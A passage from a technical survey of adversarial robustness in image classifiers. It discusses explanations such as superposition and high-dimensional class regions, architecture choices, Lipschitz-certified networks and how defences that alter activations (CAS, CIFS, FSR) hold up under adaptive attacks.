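The main reason to doubt this explanation is that adversarial training works better in the model than in practice. In the model, training against a single-step attack gives nearly perfect accuracy under every perturbation of the same size, with no loss of clean accuracy. In practice, single-step training can collapse, and even PGD training leaves many errors and lowers clean accuracy. Unlike the model's inputs, real photographs are not sums of perpendicular patterns, and Allen-Zhu and Li expect the mixtures in real networks to have more structure than those in their theorem. These differences suggest that removing mixtures is at most part of what adversarial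 training does.

### More features than dimensions

A layer can represent more features than it has units if only a few features are present at a time. It gives each feature a direction v_i, and some of these directions have to overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If feature i has strength a_i, the layer's activations are h = Σ a_i v_i, and reading off feature j along its own direction of length 1 gives

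v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others. If two of those are present at strength 1, they add 0.2 to the feature's reading, and a threshold can filter that out. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 1 to the reading, as much as if the feature itself were present at strength 1.

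*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in a small network that compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When the features were rarer, the network packed more of them into the same space and generally became more vulnerable to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing, and in one pair of networks it halved the average interference between features. On this account, a robust network gives up some of its capacity to represent features, which would explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean inputs and why larger networks help.

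The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody can yet control the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The rebuilt activations were more accurate for robust ImageNet networks than for ordinary ones. They take this as a sign of less superposition, but activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild.

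PGD also raised the average number of active autoencoder features in the last stage of a ResNet-18 from 126 to 351, while single-step FGSM raised it only to 128. Since FGSM also fools standard networks, a large rise in that stage doesn't seem to be necessary for an attack to succeed.

#### Taking the compression away

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which they could recalculate the correct label after any perturbation. The input has a group of numbers for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest total. A linear network has to pass the input through a layer of hidden units. PGD found adversarial examples when there were fewer hidden units than classes, but found none in 1,000 attempts when there were as many units as classes.

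In the compressed networks, the perturbations that PGD found closely matched the predicted direction,

δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_t − w_s),

where W_e holds the first layer's weights, and w_t and w_s are the output weights of the target and original classes. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weak evidence for superposition, since the formula gives the best ℓ2 attack on any two-layer linear network. The lack of adversarial examples without compression is much more informative.

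The task also gives an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% of attacks carried over when the input groups were independent and networks arranged the classes differently, compared with 98% when correlations in the inputs forced every network into almost the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlaps between classes in the final weights to predict how an attack would change the logits of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between the predicted and measured changes was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Geometry explains part of this drop, because a two-dimensional layer has few directions in which an attack can favour one class over another. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a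 similar effect without a narrow layer. As it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe the form an attack takes, not whether it succeeds. The undefended WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench has 640 dimensions before its output, enough to separate its ten classes without superposition, yet its robust accuracy is 0%. Superposition at the output therefore can't be the general cause. It could still matter in earlier layers, which may represent thousands of features, but testing that requires knowing what those features are. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that vulnerability requires it.

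### Class regions that spread through image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose a geometric cause. They consider the set of all images that a network assigns to a particular class with more than 90% probability. They argue that if this set extends in almost every direction of image space, it passes close to every image, so a small perturbation is enough to move any image into it.

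To sample the region, they started from random noise and changed it until the probability passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples spread in, using the participation ratio

d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal direction. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 100. For the standard WideResNet-28-10 it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real CIFAR-10 images of a single class it was about 10, and a different method gave about 20.

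The theory implies that adversarial training has to shrink these regions, and that full robustness requires regions about as low-dimensional as natural images. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with a wide range of robust accuracy. More robust networks had lower-dimensional regions, which also lay further from random noise images. The most robust networks still had regions of about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, at around 80 to 140 dimensions, some samples that had begun as noise looked like a deer, a dog or a horse.

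The test shows only a correlation, because the networks differed in architecture, training data and training method, and nobody changed the dimension alone. The sampling method may also produce part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a fragile network needs only a tiny change to classify noise as a cat, the samples remain almost pure noise and their participation ratio stays near 3,072. Fragility could therefore cause the high measured dimension, rather than result from it.

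Salvatore and colleagues support the causal claim with a calculation for ellipsoids in a 3,072-dimensional space. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to the maximum, the average squared distance from a random point to its surface falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, so high dimension alone doesn't bring the region within an attacker's reach.

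One of the 18 networks is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the theory. It has 43.21% robust accuracy, but its class regions have between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while the regions for at least some classes stay almost as high-dimensional as those of an undefended network. One could test the theory directly by penalising the spread of the regions during training, without using adversarial examples, and checking whether robust accuracy rises.

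### Networks that have learned nothing

Sensitive directions exist even before training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study convolutional networks with random weights that choose between two classes by the sign of their output. They prove that for any input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step changes the sign with at least 95% probability. The length of this step does not grow with the size of the image, while the length of a typical image with d values grows in proportion to √d. The step is therefore about 1/√d as long as the image, which is essentially the smallest ratio possible.

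The proof combines three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output is at most some constant a in size.
- Its gradient has a length of at least some constant C.
- The gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the input.

The slope therefore stays above 2C/3, so following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign. With some extra work, one can show that a single gradient step also flips the sign.

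"Most" in the paper's title means most random draws of the weights. The theorem requires independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and a large enough image. It also requires a smooth activation function, which rules out the ordinary ReLU, although earlier theorems cover ReLUs in fully connected networks.

The theorem shows that a network can be vulnerable without non-robust features in the data, mixtures left by training, or much growth in the perturbation from layer to layer. The random network maps a long image vector to a small output, so a short perturbation can reverse the output without being amplified. Standard training may therefore fail to remove a weakness that was there from the start, as well as add new ones.

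But a random network hasn't learned any correct answers, and its output is close to zero for every input. Training pushes the outputs for different classes apart, so the theorem doesn't automatically apply to trained networks. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) makes this objection to earlier theorems on random networks and extends the one-step result to trained networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The weights of networks that learn useful features usually move much further. In the networks that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, most units' trained weights had little correlation with their starting weights. Random weights also can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because two independently drawn networks have unrelated gradients. The directions that trained networks share must come from the data or the training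 process.

### Which accounts fit together?

Most of these accounts can be true at once. A network starts out with sensitive directions, and using some non-robust patterns in the images then lowers its training loss. Gradient descent may encode those patterns in the weights as dense mixtures, and superposition may add interference when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A dense mixture meets the definition of a non-robust feature, since it correlates with the label and a small perturbation can reverse that correlation. High-dimensional class regions could result from any of these causes.

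Researchers disagree mainly about whether adversarial training removes whole features, faint traces within each feature, or overlaps between features. Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in toy experiments once each class had its own dimension, while Allen-Zhu and Li proved that standard training produces vulnerable networks even when the patterns are at right angles. These results don't settle the disagreement, because they come from different tasks and can both hold.

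An experiment on images built from a large, known set of patterns could distinguish the three explanations. Researchers would train one network too narrow to give each pattern its own direction and another easily wide enough, check that the wide one keeps the patterns separate, and attack both. If only the narrow network were vulnerable, superposition would be the likely cause. If the wide one were also vulnerable, they could subtract the traces of other patterns from each unit's weights, without adversarial training, and run a fresh attack on the edited network. A rise in robust accuracy with no loss of clean accuracy would favour feature purification. If robust accuracy rose but clean accuracy fell, the traces had been helping the network classify, which would favour the non-robust feature account.

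## How much can a better architecture add?

If an attack succeeds because a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, we could try building the network from layers that amplify it less. Some researchers keep adversarial training and look for architectures that become more robust when trained this way. Others design networks whose structure limits the growth, so that they should resist small perturbations without training on adversarial examples.

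### Redesigned convolutional networks

Most research on adversarial training still uses WideResNets, which date from 2016. To test a new design fairly, researchers have to train the old and new networks in the same way, because data and training methods often matter more than the design. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) made one such comparison for their RobustResNets in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, and Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) made several for their RaWideResNets in *Robust Principles*. Wu and colleagues compared a vision transformer, ViT-B/2, with a published WideResNet. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

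| Original network | New network | Synthetic images | Original | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | RobustResNet-A4 | None | 52.80% | 56.29% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | RaWideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 61.66% | 65.11% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 65.02% | 66.33% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 70.69% | 71.31% |

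#### Depth, width and blocks

A WideResNet normally has the same number of blocks and the same widening factor in each of its three stages. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks, many of which varied these numbers between stages. The best had fewer blocks and a smaller widening factor in the last stage. For a given amount of computation, deep and narrow networks beat shallow and wide ones, up to a point. RobustResNet-A4 has stages of 27, 28 and 13 blocks, with widening factors of 10, 14 and 6. A WideResNet-70-16 has 11 blocks and a widening factor of 16 in every stage. The two networks use about the same computation, but RobustResNet-A4 has 147 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the WideResNet.

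Peng and colleagues found a similar rule on ImageNet. They divided the number of channels in each stage by the number of blocks, and averaged the results over all stages except the last. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, while a standard ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. Their redesigned ResNet-50 has 36, 72 and 140 channels in its first three stages and 5, 8 and 13 blocks, so its ratio is

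(36/5 + 72/8 + 140/13) / 3 ≈ 9.

They cite earlier work in which shrinking the last stage lowered a network's Lipschitz constant, which would connect the rule to how much perturbations grow. But both teams chose their designs by robust accuracy, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

The layout of each block also affects robustness. Huang and colleagues started with a large network that had 54.5% accuracy under a 40-step attack and used basic blocks of two 3-by-3 convolutions. Switching to bottleneck blocks, which reduce the number of channels before the 3-by-3 convolution and restore it afterwards, raised accuracy to 55.1%. Splitting that convolution into several smaller ones raised it to 56.9%, and adding a module that reweights the channels raised it to 57.8%.

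#### Do the gains last?

The gain from Peng and colleagues' redesign shrinks as the network and the training set grow. With a million synthetic images, it is 3.5 points for the WideResNet-28-10 and 1.3 for the WideResNet-70-16. With 50 million images, it is 0.38 points, or 38 test images out of 10,000. When Huang and colleagues trained WideResNets repeatedly, the scores had standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 points, so part of the 0.38-point gain could be chance. The gain also depends on the attack, since the same two networks differ by 1.4 points under 20-step PGD.

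The gains were much larger on ImageNet, where Peng and colleagues used no synthetic images. At 4/255, the redesign raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%. It raised a larger network's accuracy from 42.00% to 48.94%, even though the redesigned version had fewer parameters.

### Smooth activation functions and normalisation

The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero. The SiLU function,

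SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)),

has a similar shape but no jump. Replacing ReLU with SiLU in an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised its accuracy on ImageNet under ten-step PGD from 30.6% to 34.1%. GELU, another smooth function, raised it to 33.1%. Peng and colleagues also tried versions with adjustable shapes, but none beat plain SiLU.

Peng and colleagues cite research that attributes SiLU's benefit to better gradient updates during training. SiLU probably doesn't help by limiting the growth of perturbations, because its slope reaches about 1.1, which lets it amplify a change slightly more than a ReLU can.

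This would also explain why the benefit depends on the training method. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, smooth functions were mostly no better than ReLU under basic adversarial training, but SiLU helped under a stronger training method. Exempting the learned scale and shift in batch normalisation from weight decay was also crucial. Earlier reports of large gains from smooth functions may therefore hold only for particular settings.

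Huang and colleagues also considered group normalisation, which calculates its statistics from groups of channels in the current image, but they kept batch normalisation in their final design. The gains in the table therefore don't come from changing the normalisation layer.

### Transformers and the first layers

The first stage of a network, called the stem, divides the image into separate patches in a standard vision transformer and applies overlapping filters in a convolutional network. Peng and colleagues tested both kinds of stem in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 31.7% with separate 4-by-4 patches and 33.1% with a convolutional stem that shrinks the image more gradually. When they made the patches overlap as much as possible, accuracy rose to 33.2%, so overlap seems to account for most of the difference.

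Wu and colleagues point out that transformers lead RobustBench's ImageNet list, while WideResNets dominate its CIFAR lists. They attribute this to the amount of training data. A convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a convolutional network doesn't have to learn that neighbouring pixels are related or that an object can appear anywhere. A transformer has to learn much of this from examples, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, compared with more than a million in ImageNet. RobustBench lists an earlier transformer, XCiT-L12, at only 57.58% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with extra data.

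Synthetic images removed this disadvantage. With 50 million of them and the same 2,000 epochs of training, ViT-B/2 overtook the WideResNet-70-16 while using a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per image. The comparison was not exact, because Wu and colleagues used a different optimiser (the rule for updating weights) and a lower TRADES β. The optimiser alone doesn't explain the result, since switching a WideResNet-28-10 to it raised robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

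Part of the transformers' lead on ImageNet may also come from comparing them with outdated convolutional networks. Peng and colleagues' redesign added as much on ImageNet as several years of better training methods added on CIFAR-10.

### Networks that cannot amplify a perturbation

A network can also have a limit on growth built in. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The earlier rule that turns a gap between logits into a guarantee then becomes especially simple: no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

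R = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / √2

can change the label. For example, if the logits are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the gap is 0.3 and R is about 0.21. This certifies the prediction at 36/255 (0.14) but not at 72/255 (0.28), two of the radii that researchers usually report. The certificate takes one pass through the network, while randomised smoothing needs thousands. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the rule for other norms.

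A large gap between a network's top two logits gives little protection unless there is also a limit on how fast the logits can change with the input. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 closes it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is certified to keep its prediction on the same image under any perturbation of length up to 0.24, which requires a gap of only about 0.34.

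#### How to build them

The simplest way to enforce the limit is to divide each layer's weights by their largest singular value. But this also shrinks every other direction, and the shrinkage accumulates over the layers. Most recent designs use orthogonal matrices instead, which preserve the length of every vector. Because these matrices stretch no direction more than another, they also avoid the large overestimate that usually comes from multiplying the layers' bounds together.

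Designers can guarantee that a weight matrix is orthogonal by calculating it from unrestricted numbers. For any square matrix θ, the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ) is orthogonal. In two dimensions it is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), designed to scale to billions of parameters, updates the orthogonal matrices directly. This takes less computation, but small numerical errors build up, so the method restores exact orthogonality after every epoch.

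Instead of ordinary convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction to combine information from neighbouring positions. Shifting values doesn't change their overall length. LipNeXt also doesn't use attention, which transformers use to relate patches to one another. Attention multiplies parts of the input together, so doubling the input quadruples the scores that decide how much each patch influences another. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

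#### What the limit costs

Limiting the Lipschitz constant to 1 excludes few classifiers in principle. Dividing all the logits by the same positive constant leaves every prediction unchanged, so any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant has an equally accurate version that meets the limit. But the gaps between that version's logits may be so small that almost no robustness can be certified. The hard part is getting large gaps from layers that each obey the limit.

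ReLUs make this harder. A small network can compute the absolute value of x as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer has weights (1, −1) and the second has weights (1, 1), so each has a Lipschitz constant of √2. Dividing each by √2 to meet the limit turns the output into |x|/2. The slope and any gap that depends on it are then half of what the limit allows. LipNeXt avoids this loss by taking the absolute values of some channels directly and leaving the rest unchanged.

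Brau and colleagues report proofs that some designs, including ReLU networks with skip connections, can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They know of no such proof for functions with several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs. Hu and colleagues say that, in practice, earlier models often failed to fit even the training images of CIFAR-100. *LiST* (2026) states that the Lipschitz constraint often prevents the large gaps that certification requires.

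#### The best certified results

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network that also uses orthogonal layers. It shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to the given ℓ2 radius.

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
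| LipNeXt | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Adding synthetic images raises the certified accuracy of both BRONet and LipNeXt by more than switching from BRONet to LipNeXt does. LipNeXt is also several times larger than BRONet in these comparisons. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 measurement in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

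Adversarial training still gives much higher scores. Wu and colleagues' larger transformer, ViT-L/2, has 86.06% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is slightly larger than 108/255. Some of the 30-point difference comes from comparing AutoAttack's upper bound on robust accuracy with LipNeXt's certified lower bound, since LipNeXt may resist perturbations that its certificate doesn't cover. The certificates also provide little information about robustness on the main benchmark. Its ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, so certifying an image against them would require a gap of about 2.5 between the logits.

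On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. BRONet has 40.7% certified accuracy with only 86 million parameters, though it used synthetic images and LipNeXt did not. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt for a radius of 1, its clean accuracy fell to 41.0% and its certified accuracy was 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the previous best Lipschitz network they list.

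#### When a certificate is wrong

The proofs treat weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found adversarial examples that violated the certificates of a formally verified program. An attacker who controls the weights can also make that program issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets.

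Some certifiers also estimate a layer's largest singular value with a method that approaches it from below. If the method stops early, the certifier underestimates the Lipschitz constant and overestimates the certified radius. Murray proposes bounding the rounding errors separately, and Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the singular value from above. Both fixes are practical, so certificates are still worth using, but their implementations need careful checking.

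### Networks as stable dynamical systems

A neural ODE replaces a series of residual blocks, each computing x + f(x), with the continuous process that they approximate. A numerical solver calculates the final state from

dx/dt = f(x).

Designers of neural ODEs can borrow from stability theory. A state that starts close enough to a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium stays close to it. A 2021 defence added a neural ODE block to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. The block was meant to bring the features of a clean image and its perturbed copy near the same equilibrium.

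Attacks built for the underlying WideResNet lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%, which is below the WideResNet's robust accuracy on its own. These attacks did not use the ODE block's gradients, so their success suggests that the block had kept AutoAttack from finding useful gradients rather than removing adversarial examples.

Even with better gradients, stability protects only states that start near the right resting point. The WideResNet processes the image first, and may already have amplified the perturbation enough to move the features towards another class. Two similar images on opposite sides of a decision boundary must also end up at different resting points, so some small differences have to grow.

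Kuehn and Wöhrer control the growth directly. Their 2026 method adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss + γ · average of max(λ, δ)

Here λ is the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent for a training example, measured over the early part of the process. The number γ sets the penalty's strength, and δ is a threshold below which the penalty no longer pushes the exponent down. The test data were two interlocking crescents of points, with two inputs per example.

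Penalising growth over the whole process barely changed the classifications, because the final linear layer compensated. Penalising growth only in the early part widened the band of uncertain predictions around the decision boundary, and the network still separated the classes. This penalty also took less computation, because the amount needed rises with the square of the time covered.

A wider uncertain band makes mistakes less confident, but doesn't by itself move the boundary away from the data. An attacker might still be able to change the label with the same perturbation as before. Kuehn and Wöhrer leave image classification to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the method would raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

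### Architecture against data and compute

More data and longer training have added more robustness than redesigning convolutional networks. Peng and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 scored 65.02% after 400 epochs with a million synthetic images. Their redesign, RaWideResNet, added 1.3 points. Training the original network for 2,000 epochs with 50 million images instead added 5.7 points. The top network on RobustBench is also an ordinary WideResNet, though deeper. It trained on 300 million synthetic images and scores 2.6 points higher than the best RaWideResNet.

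Transformers are better evidence that architecture helps. ViT-L/2 scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000, so much of its success also came from longer training. But it finished 1.3 points above RobustBench's top WideResNet, which also trained for 10,000 epochs and used six times as many synthetic images of better quality. Wu and colleagues expect that ViT-L/2 would improve further with those images.

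A better design can also save a lot of computation. RobustResNet-A1, the smallest network in Huang and colleagues' series, reaches 54.42% robust accuracy with 19 million parameters. WideResNet-70-16 reaches 52.80% with the same training method, although it has 14 times as many parameters and needs almost eight times as much computation per image.

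## Do defences that alter activations hold up against strong attacks?

Adversarial examples tend to raise activations, to activate channels that clean images seldom activate, and to cause unusual growth between layers. Several teams have tried to defend networks by correcting the activations, so that less of the attack reaches later layers. Others use these signs to detect attacks, without changing the activations.

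One difficulty with all of these defences is that researchers measured the marks under attacks that were not designed to avoid them. Inserting a correction s into a network that computes h(g(x)) produces a new network, h(s(g(x))), and an attacker who knows s can attack the whole of it. The correction helps only if the new network is less sensitive to small changes in x. Otherwise, any rise in measured robust accuracy comes from gradient masking.

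### Pruning, competition and clustering

Stochastic activation pruning keeps a random selection of a layer's activations and sets the rest to zero. The chance of keeping an activation is proportional to its absolute value, so most small activations become zero. This randomness weakens ordinary attacks, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with stochastic activation pruning on CIFAR-10 and measured 46.35% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. When the attack averaged its gradients over many random selections, robust accuracy fell to 19.98%.

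The k-winners-take-all defence by Xiao and colleagues, which did badly against Square Attack, keeps the k largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. With the largest 20% of activations kept, Bai and colleagues measured 50.72% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 16.72% under an averaged 100-step attack. They blame randomness for the failure of both defences, but k-winners-take-all isn't random. A better explanation is that a small change in its input can change its output abruptly.

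Suppose k is 1, so only the largest activation passes to the next layer. Two units have activations of 1.00 and 0.99, and the next layer gives them weights of +1 and −1, so the output is 1.00. If an attacker raises the second activation by 0.02, it becomes the larger one and the output changes to −1.01. The gradient at the starting point does not show this jump, because the second unit is switched off there and its slope is zero. An attack that averages over many nearby points can detect it.

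The jumps also make the network more sensitive. RobustBench reports an adaptive test in which an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with k-winners-take-all had 0.16% robust accuracy, compared with more than 40% for such a network with adversarial training alone. This is probably because the attack used in training couldn't find the jumps either, so the network learned from nearly harmless perturbations.

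Another early defence restricted the hidden space by adding a term to the training loss. The term pulls the hidden activations of each class towards a common centre and pushes the centres apart, so that a perturbation must move the activations further to change the prediction. RobustBench lists this defence at 89.16% clean accuracy and 0.28% robust accuracy. Widening the gaps between classes helps only if perturbations don't grow along with them. For example, a layer that multiplied all its outputs by ten would move the class centres ten times further apart, but it would also make every perturbation ten times larger.

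Feature denoising treats the perturbation as noise in the feature maps. It inserts a block that, as Gonçalves and colleagues describe it, combines non-local filtering with a small convolution. Non-local filtering replaces the value at each position with an average over all positions, weighted towards similar ones. Averaging cancels random noise well, but it doesn't cancel changes that an attacker has chosen to point the same way at many positions. Neither RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list nor the comparison of add-on modules below includes feature denoising, so it is hard to say how much robustness it adds by current standards.

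### Suppressing the channels that attacks use

Bai and colleagues had found that attacked images activate channels that clean images of the same class rarely use. Their defence, Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), adds a small classifier to a layer near the end of the network and uses its weights to decide which channels to keep. If f_k is channel k and f̂_k is its average over all positions, the module gives class c the score

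Σ_k f̂_k · M_(k,c),

where M holds the module's learned weights. It picks the class ŷ with the highest score and multiplies each channel by its weight for that class:

f̃_k = f_k · M_(k,ŷ)

Later layers receive f̃ instead of f. During training, the module uses the correct label y instead of ŷ. The training loss on attacked images is

CE(network output, y) + (β/S) · Σ_s CE(output of module s, y),

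where CE is cross-entropy, S is the number of modules and β sets their importance.

Near its decision boundary, a module meant to suppress an attack can amplify it instead. Suppose two channels have averages of 0.8 and 0.6, and the module's weights for them are 0.9 and 0.1 for "dog", and 0.1 and 0.9 for "cat". Dog scores 0.78 and cat 0.62, so the module multiplies the averages by the dog weights and passes on 0.72 and 0.06. If an attack moves the original averages to 0.7 and 0.75, cat scores higher, at 0.745 to 0.705, and the module passes on 0.07 and 0.675. The attack changes the module's input by a distance of 0.18 and its output by 0.89, about five times as much.

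#### CAS under stronger attacks

Bai and colleagues used attacks that targeted the network's loss and the module's loss together. On a ResNet-18, CAS raised robust accuracy from 46.50% to 48.88% under 20-step PGD, and from 48.97% to 53.33% under the C&W attack, which here means PGD with a loss based on the gap between logits. The improvement depended on the module's suppression, since training with the extra classifier but without the reweighting gave only 44.20% under PGD. The module worked best in the last block and reduced robust accuracy to 40.26% in the second.

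Some of the other results look suspiciously high. A black-box attack that reduced the accuracy of a network with ordinary adversarial training to 45.05% left the CAS network at 83.32%, close to its clean accuracy of 86.79%. A network trained with MART and CAS scored 69.91% under C&W, 58.21% under PGD and 48.45% under AutoAttack. When a network's accuracy differs by more than 20 points between attacks, the weaker attacks are probably failing for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

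An appendix to the same paper has a table of AutoAttack results for CAS. It gives robust accuracy for the best and last versions of each network during training.

| Training method | Best, without CAS | Best, with CAS | Last, without CAS | Last, with CAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.58% | 47.40% | 41.90% | 44.74% |
| TRADES | 48.28% | 48.40% | 47.46% | 48.38% |
| MART | 47.06% | 48.45% | 45.45% | 46.39% |

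CAS adds between 0.1 and 1.4 points to the best versions and between 0.9 and 2.8 to the last ones. Bai and colleagues take this as proof that the improvement is real and doesn't come from misleading gradients. They also point out that CAS withstood the averaged attacks that had broken stochastic pruning and k-winners-take-all. But those attacks were designed for random or discontinuous defences and were weaker against CAS than plain PGD, leaving it with higher scores of 53.20% and 56.47%, so surviving them is weak evidence.

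*CIFS* reports a test designed for CAS, in which the attacker chooses how much weight to put on the CAS modules. The network had two of these modules and a clean accuracy of 86.73%.

| Target of 20-step PGD | Robust accuracy with CAS |
|---|---|
| Final output only | 88.45% |
| Final output and modules, weighted as in training | 49.76% |
| First module only | 45.29% |

The same network without CAS scored 46.62%. The attack in the first row clearly failed, because the network was more accurate under it than on clean images. The module's choice of class works like a switch, and the gradient of the final output gives little information about how to flip it. Attacking the module directly flips the switch, and the later layers follow. CAS seems to add about three points when the attack uses the weighting from training, but it lowers accuracy by one point when the attack's target is better chosen.

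Two later comparisons found that CAS slightly lowers accuracy under AutoAttack. *CIFS* reports 42.70% with CAS and 44.00% with adversarial training alone, using a reduced version of AutoAttack on 2,000 images. Gonçalves and colleagues found 43.40% with CAS and 44.28% without it. These differences are small enough to depend on training details, but together with the module attack they leave little reason to believe in the original gain.

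#### CIFS

Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS) also uses a small classifier, called a probe, but it doesn't rely on the probe's first choice. It adds up the probe's two largest logits and computes the gradient g_k of this sum with respect to each channel. A positive g_k means that the channel supports at least one of the two leading classes strongly enough to outweigh any effect on the other. The module then multiplies channel k by

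m_k = exp(g_k/T) / Σ_j exp(g_j/T),

with T = 1 in the main experiments. These multipliers are never negative, whereas a negative weight in CAS reverses a channel's sign.

Using the top two classes is sensible because the correct class is often second when it isn't first. Under 20-step PGD, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first for 46.62% of images, and first or second for 71.71%. When *CIFS* tested a version that used only the top class, every attack that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network. With two classes, an attack on the probes left them 48.72% accurate, but the network's final output was correct for 54.96% of images.

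The evaluation was also more careful than the one for CAS. The attacker tried several weightings between the final output and the probes, and the paper reports the most damaging one for each attack. But the four-point gain under 100-step PGD applies only to the version of the network from the end of training. For the best version, *CIFS* reports 49.76% accuracy with the module and 49.47% without it. For a WideResNet-28-10, the best version was worse with the module, at 52.03% compared with 54.17%. CIFS therefore seems to work mainly by reducing robust overfitting, which stopping training early also does without an added module.

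The AutoAttack results conflict on whether CIFS helps. In a reduced test, which used 2,000 images and only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, the last version of the CIFS network scored 46.20% and the network without CIFS scored 44.00%. Gonçalves and colleagues ran all four attacks on their own copies and got 43.65% with CIFS and 44.28% without. Their comparison deserves more weight because it used the full attack, though neither team repeated the other's training run exactly.

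### Repairing features and flattening them

Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), from 2023, was motivated by the concern that suppressed channels may still contain useful information. It learns a mask that splits the activations into robust and non-robust parts, then tries to recover what is useful in the non-robust part with a small extra network. In tests by Gonçalves and colleagues, FSR raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.6 points with ordinary adversarial training, 0.5 with TRADES and 0.3 with MART. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the score of an adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10 from 23.70% to 22.28%.

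MeanSparse needs no retraining. It is an operator that a designer adds to a finished, adversarially trained network, and it replaces every activation close to its channel's mean μ with the mean itself:

a → μ if |a − μ| ≤ T, and a → a otherwise

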